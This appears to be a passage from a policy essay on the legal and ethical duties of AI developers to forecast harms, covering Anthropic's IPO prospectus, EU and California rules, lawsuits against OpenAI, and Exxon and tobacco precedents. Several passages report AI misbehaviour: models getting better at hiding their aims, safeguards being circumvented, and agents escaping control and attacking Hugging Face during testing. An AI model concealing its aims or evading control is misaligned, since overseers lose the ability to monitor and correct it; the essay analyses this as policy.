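Amodei could leave out such a threshold because nobody regulates what an essay must contain. By contrast, anyone selling shares to the American public must tell buyers what could go wrong, and newer rules in the European Union and California require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks. But describing a danger also creates evidence that the developer knew about it, which people may use in court if the harm occurs.

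### Selling shares

A company selling shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC requires the prospectus to describe the material factors that make the shares risky. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may never happen, American courts consider both the probability and the size of the effect, so even a small chance that a product will ruin the company can be material.

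Investors who lose money on shares they bought in an offering can sue if the prospectus contained a material falsehood or was misleading because of what it left out. They don't have to prove that the company lied, or even that it was careless. The directors and the banks that sold the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated reasonably. Investors who sue over remarks in an interview generally have to prove that the speaker meant to deceive them or was reckless.

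In 1995, Congress gave listed companies' predictions extra protection from private investor suits. Under this "safe harbour", a suit fails if the company labelled the prediction as a prediction and attached meaningful warnings about what might prove it wrong. It also fails if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew the prediction was false. Congress excluded IPOs, where buyers have the least information.

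Under a doctrine developed by judges, investors can't successfully sue over a hopeful prediction if specific warnings came with it. In a 1993 case, investors had bought bonds to finance Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, whose prospectus expressed the belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. It didn't, but a federal appeals court dismissed their suit because the same prospectus had explained in detail why it might not. Anthropic wrote in its own prospectus that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach", but it also warned of harms, so an investor who loses money after an AI disaster will find it hard to argue that the company presented only the benefits.

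The SEC also restricts publicity before an IPO. In 2004 Google had to add its founders' *Playboy* interview to its prospectus because the interview might have counted as an improper sales pitch. If Amodei's September 2026 warning was an advertisement for Anthropic's shares, as some critics thought, the SEC could have objected on similar grounds.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The section is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's, which is 15,600 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

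The most quoted sentence in Anthropic's SEC filing begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and says that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). This is much weaker than what Amodei and Hubinger had said in public, because Anthropic gives no probability there and attributes the concern to unnamed people without adding that its chief executive shares it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

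Anthropic is blunter about the limits of its precautions, calling its safeguards "incomplete" and conceding that its best models could meaningfully help someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Its models have also become better at hiding their aims, and Anthropic's ability to measure whether they are behaving as intended "may decline as a result", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

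It also warns that a catastrophe may be too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) adds that the company has promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit, that insuring its directors is becoming more expensive, and that its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

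The limits of insurance matter because the threat of lawsuits can't deter a company from causing harm it could never pay for. Suppose an AI disaster cost $10 trillion and Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion. Even if the victims took the whole company, its shareholders would bear only 15% of the loss. A purely selfish company would therefore spend too little on preventing a disaster of that size, even if it was certain it would lose in court.

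Anthropic also admits in the filing, with unusual openness, that safety and capability conflict. It warns investors that extra safety testing could harm its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also warns that its models may develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. As AI does more of the company's research, progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Yet having AI build better AI is the core of its business plan, in Mowshowitz's reading, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

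Investors don't learn from Anthropic's IPO filing how the company would choose between their interests and its stated public purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the two. But experts quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) say its governance gives it wide leeway to decide whether it is serving that purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a fairly large stake can sue directors for getting the balance wrong. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing neglects the risks to everyone but investors, and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

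### More sincere, or only more numerous?

The length of the risk section is poor evidence that the company is sincere. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, according to Mills's figures. Lawyers have good reason to recommend one more warning, and a company would take that advice whether or not it was sincere, because investors may sue over a risk it left out but will hardly ever sue over one that never materialised.

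Long lists of risks can still be informative. Campbell, Chen and colleagues found in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014) that companies facing more risk wrote more about it, and that investors took those disclosures into account. But they studied ordinary business risks, which show up in share prices and lawsuits within a few years.

Liability seems to make companies more truthful about what has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook over a risk factor that described misuse of people's data as only a possibility, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. Companies now have a strong reason not to describe past events as hypothetical. Anthropic admits that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and a reader can check the claim about the past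 against the incidents the company has disclosed.

Forecasts of extinction are different because no investor could prove that a 10% chance was really 1%, and if extinction happened there would be nobody to sue. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), published seven weeks before the prospectus, described Anthropic's dilemma. If the company repeated its staff's fears, it would give hostile lawyers a written admission to use against it. If it understated them, it would contradict public statements by the head of its alignment science team. The article predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophe as a matter of regulation, reputation and liability.

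Anthropic did roughly that, although it kept the word "existential". Leaving out its leaders' numbers probably carried little legal risk, since a buyer who already knew the omitted information can't recover money for the omission, and newspapers had been quoting Amodei's 25% for a year. His earlier candour may therefore have made a vague prospectus safer.

### Duties to forecast

The European Union comes closest to making developers forecast harms. Its AI Act requires companies whose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

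Under the safety chapter, a developer must divide each danger into levels, usually according to what a model can do, and explain which safeguards each level would require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and other companies' forecasts. The developer must state its assumptions and uncertainties. For each systemic risk, it must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words.

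California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they would do if it could. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. They don't have to give dates for the harms they foresee. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI lobbied against the law in 2025 and then, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, said the law should go further.

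| | EU Code of Practice (safety chapter) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Signatories with systemic-risk models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from such weapons, AI acting without oversight, or AI evading control |
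| Forecast of dates | Yes | No |
| What the public sees | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce the risk | The framework and summaries of risk assessments, with some redactions |
| What only officials see | The full framework and reports on each model | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

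Neither set of rules names job losses among these dangers, so displacement forecasts remain entirely voluntary.

The European forecasts would be the most useful evidence on whether developers mean what they say, but the public may never see them. Developers send the full framework to the EU's AI Office and publish at most a summary. Officials there can compare the confidential forecasts with a developer's public statements. If the forecast dates were much later than those its chief executive gave in interviews, the interviews would look like hype, and if they were earlier, the company would be playing down the danger in public.

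California's SB 53 is the more direct rule against insincere forecasts. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. This applies to exaggeration as well as false reassurance, so a developer that invented a danger to impress investors would break the law. However, the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. It would be very hard to prove that a forecast of 25% was unreasonable or made in bad faith, because many AI researchers outside the companies put the risk at 10% or more.

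It is easier to catch a company breaking its own framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing so when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated as a "High" cybersecurity risk. Whether or not the accusation is right, it shows developers the risk of being precise, because a promise of a particular safeguard at a particular level is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate measures". A developer that weakens its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the public can at least see what changed.

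In a letter to California's governor during the debate over the bill, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California would then have depended on European or federal officials to check what the developers did after signing. The legislature didn't adopt that general exemption.

### Warnings as evidence

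Manufacturers have long had a duty to warn people about their products' foreseeable dangers. If a developer knows that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and doesn't warn users, an injured user can cite the missing warning, although American courts are still deciding when AI software counts as a product. A useful warning has to reach the user and help them avoid the particular harm, so an interview about extinction would not fulfil this duty. A warning also doesn't normally excuse a design that the manufacturer could reasonably have made safer, and it can't help people who never used the product, such as the owners of a server that an AI agent attacks.

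Speaking can also make a developer easier to sue for negligence, because people must take reasonable care to prevent harm they can foresee. Judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is reasonable if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Amodei has put the possible damage from a swarm of agents at hundreds of billions of dollars. If a court accepted $200 billion and a probability of 1% (a figure invented for this example), P × L would be $2 billion, so a developer that skipped a $500 million safeguard against the attack would look negligent. Courts rarely do the sum, but a developer that publishes its own P and L makes the plaintiff's argument much easier.

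California used OpenAI's warnings in a milder way when it sued the company on 16 November 2026. The state had begun investigating after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Huo (2026), *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", mainly because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight.

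In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's forecasts serve as supporting evidence. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, writes that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks "for nearly a decade" while assuring the public that it had suitable safeguards, including close monitoring and secure test environments. He calls the assurances misleading, which *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) also emphasises, but he doesn't call the warnings false. The warnings help to show that OpenAI understood the danger, which makes the assurances look worse.

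Bonta also quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He uses the quotation to show that the problem is urgent, but a court could find OpenAI liable for the Hugging Face attack without deciding whether the employees are right. Bonta's allegations, which OpenAI may defeat, don't depend much on the company's public forecasts. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Evidence like that would show that an escape was foreseeable even if OpenAI had never made a public forecast.

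Florida makes weaker use of a forecast in its June 2026 suit against OpenAI and Altman. The suit alleges negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and other wrongs, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes a February 2015 blog post in which Altman wrote that superhuman AI might wipe people out because "it simply doesn't care about us much either way". The state presents the post as proof that Altman knew his project could cause human extinction.

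Altman wrote the post, which warned of indifferent superintelligence, ten months before OpenAI launched and more than seven years before ChatGPT. The harms in Florida's suit include suicides, shootings and children's dependence on a chatbot, and his warning does not make any of those more foreseeable. A jury might still think worse of him for predicting the end of the world and then going into the AI business. The complaint also accuses the defendants of making no effort to tell the public about ChatGPT's dangers. That accusation is consistent with citing the post, because Altman warned of a different danger from the ones that, according to the state, hurt ChatGPT's users.

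Under American rules of evidence, if a company fixes a dangerous staircase after an accident, the victim generally can't use the repair to prove negligence, because lawmakers didn't want to discourage repairs. No similar rule excludes a warning the company gave about the staircase before anyone fell.

### Reassurance and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI on incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency later sought testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the investigation to investors and warned that it could be costly and force changes to its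 models.

The FTC can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It could challenge "Our models run under constant supervision" if company records showed otherwise. "AI may kill us all" is an opinion about the future, and few people would buy a subscription because of it. An exaggerated warning could in theory be deceptive if it made customers think a product was more capable than it was. The FTC has pursued inflated claims about AI before, including those of DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human lawyer. But it is much easier to challenge a company's boast that its product works than its warning that a future product might be dangerously capable.

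### Calling for a slowdown together

Developers that warn of catastrophe may also want to act together to prevent it, which creates a separate problem under competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

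The subscribers have to show there was an agreement. Executives don't normally break competition law by making similar speeches, even if each hopes the others are listening. The companies also haven't behaved much like a cartel. OpenAI paused some training on its own and said its next models would arrive on time, and Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down by itself.

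An actual agreement between developers to slow down would be legally dangerous, however good its purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept safety as a justification for suppressing competition. American companies may, however, jointly ask the government for a law that restricts them all, even if it also hurts their rivals. Amodei's request for a federal speed limit is therefore much safer than an offer to slow down if Altman does. The FTC has treated even a public offer as unlawful when the subject was prices. In 2006 it acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had proposed ending a price war during a call with investors.

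This gives developers a respectable reason to ask for legislation instead of agreeing among themselves, but those who never wanted to slow down can also use it as an excuse. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make the excuse less convincing by specifying which safety talks companies can hold.

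### Which way the incentives point

A developer's lawyers would probably advise it to warn investors about every risk, promise as little as possible and avoid reassuring anyone. They would also be wary of stating probabilities, which can help a plaintiff and give the company almost no protection in court. American law therefore encourages warnings that are broad, undated and hard to prove wrong. The European code encourages better forecasts but lets developers keep most of the detail from the public.

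A company that says nothing also takes a legal risk, because it may breach its duty to warn, and plaintiffs can demand its test results and internal messages, which may damage it more than any public statement. The law deters developers from saying exactly how dangerous AI is, though probably not from saying that it is dangerous. In California's suit, OpenAI's ten years of warnings would have done the company little harm if it had not also said that its tests were secure.

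## What do developers owe the public, and how should they forecast?

Broad, undated warnings may satisfy a developer's lawyers, but the people its products could harm might reasonably expect more. Amodei told Axios that developers have a duty to be honest about what is coming. He didn't set out the argument for this in full, but it seems to need three premises:

- Developers know things about the dangers of AI that other people can't find out.
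- People have a claim to know about dangers that others expose them to.
- They can prepare for those dangers only if someone tells them.

### The case for speaking

Developers have some private knowledge. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Outsiders had no access to those models, so they couldn't have tested them.

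Private knowledge matters less for forecasting job losses. In July, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, didn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*). A month earlier, Amodei had returned to a gloomier forecast, suggesting that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Both men can see the company's data, so the data evidently doesn't settle the question.

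The public may also know more than Amodei supposed in 2025, when he said most workers were unaware of what was about to happen. In August 2026 Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults about how capable AI would become, how widely people would use it and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put the median answers into an economic model. The results were close to a scenario in which employment in office and professional work falls 4% by 2030. So developers may have a stronger duty to share their data on jobs than to share their forecasts.

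One reason for AI developers to disclose risks is that anyone who puts other people at risk for profit owes them an account of it, whether or not they can act on it. On this view, the duty falls mainly on the companies creating the risk, and a professor who knows the same facts has a weaker one. This reason fits AI better than consent does. The right to know is easiest to see in medicine, where doctors must tell patients the risks of an operation because patients can refuse it, but nobody can refuse to live in a world with powerful AI.

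Developers can't owe the public a forecast of every conceivable danger, since anyone can imagine a disaster, but even an unlikely risk can matter. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction is 10%, which is 100,000 times higher. The stakes are high enough that a developer owes the public its estimate of such a risk once it has some evidence for it.

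What people can do about a warning depends on the danger. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Hospitals and water companies can respond by repairing their software. Households have no similar way to prepare for extinction, so they can only vote, protest or write to legislators.

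Some preparations have to start before the harm is visible. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposes investment accounts for every American, which workers could draw on to retrain or move. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,629 in ten years but only $1,103 in two. If the government waited for mass unemployment before opening the accounts, workers would miss most of that growth.

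If all three premises are true, developers should get the information to people who can use it, but that doesn't mean a chief executive should give it to a reporter.

### The case against

Developers have a conflict of interest when they forecast harms from their own products. In September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models weren't too dangerous. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* calls for "a modicum of skepticism" about Amodei's motives, which seems reasonable. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties hands the case to another judge. A developer can't hand over the forecast if nobody else has tested its model, but it can declare its interest and let outsiders check its evidence.

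Warnings can also frighten people needlessly. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind built to resist quantum computers. The two companies didn't publish their explanation until three days later. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that conflicting warnings had rattled markets all week, and that officials and developers were now working together to calm people. The statement said there was no immediate threat to the public. The companies might have avoided some of the alarm by saying so on 2 December, so the episode is a stronger argument against incomplete warnings than against warnings in general.

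A detailed warning can help attackers. In July, Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview, one on a new digital signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explained that neither attack affected any system in use. The weaknesses announced in December were in cryptography that people rely on, and the companies withheld their methods. Even a bare announcement helps attackers a little, because they learn that a search is worth their time. The companies answer that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research, so if they stayed silent, defenders might be the only people who didn't know.

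A harder objection is that forecasting gives a company power over which choices people think they have. Anthropic's economic framework says that some displacement "may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology". A legislator who accepts this will discuss how to compensate workers, and may not ask whether companies should sell AI as a replacement for them. Yet the framework also says that firms can use AI either to produce the same output with fewer people or to do more with the same number. How many people lose their jobs therefore depends partly on what Anthropic builds and how its customers use it, and a forecast that leaves out those choices makes the losses look inevitable.

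Critics also suspect that developers treat having warned people as permission to go on building. There is some basis for this, since an Anthropic risk report covering Claude Opus 4.6 lists "Informing the world about AI" among the benefits of Anthropic operating as a leading AI company. Developers can reasonably count this as a benefit, but only for information that people wouldn't have received from academics, journalists or former employees. Developers should warn people about a danger, but they also have to reduce it.

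The charge that developers forecast harms to absolve themselves is no reason for them to stay silent. A dam owner who neither repaired the dam nor warned the village would be worse than one who only gave the warning.

### Exxon and the tobacco companies

Exxon's scientists were warning its executives about possibly catastrophic global warming by 1977. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, a 2023 article in *Science*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested the scientists' forecasts. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company staff, and found 16 temperature projections made or reported between 1977 and 2003. The projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as those of academic and government scientists.

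Ten of the 16 projections were statistically consistent with the warming that followed, or 63%. Some came from the same graph under different assumptions about emissions. Counting each graph or table once, 10 out of 12 were consistent, or 83%. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its typical error with the error of someone who predicted no warming at all:

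skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of predicting no change)

If the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade and a model had predicted 0.15°C, the model's error would be a quarter of the error from predicting no change, so its skill would be 75%. Projections from the company's own models averaged 72%. The projections that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

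In 2000 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that the world lacked "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions", although his company's scientists had been making them for more than twenty years. Two of the article's three authors have given expert help to lawsuits against oil companies, so they have an interest too, but anyone can check the old projections against the temperature record.

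Five of the twelve Exxon documents with projections were published papers, and outside scientists knew as much as the company did. But Exxon did not publicly admit the danger. Politicians would have found an admission from a company with strong reasons to deny the danger much harder to dismiss than another academic paper.

The tobacco companies' deception was more direct. In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the companies placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised money for research. In 1963 the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, wrote privately that nicotine was addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under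 oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the leading companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades.

These cases are a strong argument against publicly denying what a company's own evidence shows, but a weaker one for publishing every fear. Exxon could calculate warming from the physics of carbon dioxide and state a margin of error, whereas no one has a comparable model of AI catastrophe. If Amodei had kept his 25% estimate to himself, he would have withheld an opinion, not a measurement. Cigarettes were also already killing people in 1954, while the catastrophes that AI developers forecast haven't happened. But waiting for the same standard of proof would be disastrous if the forecasts were right.

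AI developers also have different incentives from tobacco companies. Admitting that cigarettes cause cancer could only hurt a tobacco company, whereas AI developers have the most reason to stay silent about dangers that don't make their products sound powerful. A company that often talks about superintelligence could still behave like Exxon about a less dramatic problem, such as a failed safety test.

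### Telling governments first

Anthropic and OpenAI reported the cryptographic weaknesses to the US government before telling the public, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and moved up their own systems' switch to post-quantum standards, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. Similarly, security researchers who find a flaw in a program tell its maker privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish.

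Private warning worked reasonably well here because there was a specific secret to protect and a remedy already existed. Job losses are different because criminals can't exploit a forecast that accountants will lose their jobs, and accountants need to hear that forecast as much as officials do.

The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates on which they found them, so the public has to take this claim on trust. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, which could give it a reason to prefer delay, but there is no evidence that it delayed anything in this case.

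A developer can also choose which governments to tell. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* repeats a *Financial Times* report that Britain's AI Security Institute had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A government may also ignore a private warning, which is a real possibility when the president calls talk of AI's risks a hoax. Google's security researchers face the same problem, so they normally give a software maker 90 days before they publish. A developer could likewise set a date for making a warning public, with the dangerous details removed, whatever officials had done by then.

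### Forecasts by outsiders

Forecasters outside the companies have less to gain from alarming the public. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a tournament for specialists and for "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term questions. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups still disagreed widely after months of argument.

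These forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. Specialists gave only about a 9% chance, and superforecasters a 2% chance, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. People inside the companies could see newer models and might have done better. Independent forecasters still need the evidence, so it would be sensible for developers to supply data and test results and for outsiders to make the forecasts.

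In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers urged policymakers to prioritize research on AI's economic effects, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). In its framework, Anthropic asks for a government unit to track those effects and for rules that make developers report how customers use their models. It concedes that data from one company is incomplete.

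Anthropic's own researchers have tried something between a chief executive's forecast and an outsider's. The model by Korinek and colleagues turns assumptions about AI into consequences for the economy in 2030:

| Scenario | Size of the economy, compared with no AI | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% larger | Unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point |
| Substantial | 8.3% larger | Cognitive employment falls by 4% |
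| Extreme | 32.4% larger | Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

"Cognitive" here covers management, professional, sales and office work. Unemployment across the whole economy reaches about 12% in the extreme scenario, near the bottom of the 10 to 20% that Amodei forecast. So the lower end of his range requires something like the most drastic assumptions his company's economists modeled.

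Readers can change the assumptions in an online version and see how the results change, which they can't do with an interview. The public version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, also includes objections from outside reviewers. Some thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible. But Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities, so events can't prove them wrong. The model also leaves out the chance that displaced workers will spend less and that other people could lose their jobs as a result, which could make it too optimistic.

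### A second prospectus

Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, proposes a second prospectus, called a "Public Risk Statement", that would describe AI's harms to people who aren't investors. He and Oxfam compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed in each case and whether a remedy exists. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud and a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on software.

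His statement would cover harms that are unlikely to make headlines. He writes that Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He wants the company to report who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. A hospital could use that information more easily than an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

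Delaware law already requires a public benefit corporation like Anthropic to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results, and a second prospectus could easily do the same. Anthropic also warns investors that its statements about risk "may be used against us in litigation", so it has little reason to volunteer more of them. Much of the harm in the register also comes from other organisations' software, and Anthropic can't account for all of it. The statement would be most useful if Anthropic published it every year and had to begin by grading the previous year's forecasts.

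### Who sets the terms?

In all these arrangements, the developer has a lot of control over what outsiders learn. Dave Karpf thinks this is the main problem. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise them when they get in its way. He thinks it's a mistake to let the industry "shape the contours of its own regulatory system", even if its leaders mean well.

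Karpf thinks monitoring by evaluators like those now inside Anthropic is ineffective without the threat of government fines that backs up bank supervisors. These evaluators work beside people with the same skills who, he estimates, start at around $400,000 a year. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually, and if they earn the same, the money will probably come from people who have invested in the company. He compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

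Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asked governments to require other companies to accept evaluators, and Anthropic's June *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed legal duties to use outside evaluators and disclose risks. Karpf's better point is that a company can ask for regulation and still choose which regulation to ask for. Companies can also stop supporting regulation once there is a specific bill. Tech Policy Press' *The storm clouds looming past the state moratorium* notes that Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" and was lobbying against California's SB 1047 fifteen months later.

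Governments can listen to developers without letting them draft the rules. Darren Jones, a British politician who wants a treaty on superintelligence, wrote that people disagreed about whether the warnings were real or "marketing hype", but "either way, governments must now step in." Legislators could take evidence from developers on what the models can do, and ask people outside those companies what the law should require. Evaluators with legal powers could also have the narrow job of comparing a company's public statements with its internal forecasts and reporting any contradiction, which would have exposed Exxon.

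### One forecast, rewritten

Other people should be able to check a forecast, no matter who makes it. The table shows how Amodei might reissue his May 2025 jobs forecast so that others could check it. The probability, definitions and promised payment in the right-hand column are invented, and he has not endorsed any of them.

| | May 2025 | Checkable version, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% | The share of Americans aged 22 to 27 working in management, professional, sales or office jobs is at least 50% below its 2024 average, and unemployment is at least 10%, both averaged over six months |
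| Date | One to five years | By 31 May 2030, with a progress report every June from 2028 |
| Probability | "Could" | 15% |
| Condition | None | The economy is growing, and no new law limits the use of AI for office work |
| Evidence | AI's rapid improvement | For: AI's progress, and weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs. Against: no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers by July 2026 |
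| Financial interest | A tax on AI would cost him money | He owns shares in a company that sells AI for office work, and this forecast may raise their price |
| If it proves right | Government might tax about 3% of AI revenue | Anthropic pays 3% of its revenue to displaced workers until Congress passes such a tax |

Instead of entry-level white-collar jobs, the new version tracks young people in office occupations, whom the government's monthly household survey counts. This measure is imperfect because it includes a 26-year-old manager and leaves out a 40-year-old trainee. Requiring that the economy be growing separates the effects of AI from those of an ordinary recession, and it fits Amodei's original scenario, in which the economy was booming. But if AI layoffs themselves caused a recession, this condition would cancel the forecast even though it had essentially come true. Amodei would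 have to say in advance how he would treat that case.

The progress reports start in 2028 because the three scenarios in Anthropic's model hardly differ before the end of 2027. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves and spreads, so forecasts of its speed could be checked sooner. One outcome can't test a probability, so each report should also predict smaller things, such as young workers' share of office jobs a year later, with a range that has an 80% chance of containing the answer. After a few years there would be dozens of predictions to score.

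Anthropic has published many parts of a forecast separately. Amodei gave the dates and size of the predicted job losses, and Korinek and colleagues gave the assumptions. The economic framework lists responses to unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and above historical peaks. At about 10%, Anthropic would support rules to slow displacement, provided they applied to every firm. None of these documents gives the probability that unemployment will reach any of those levels.

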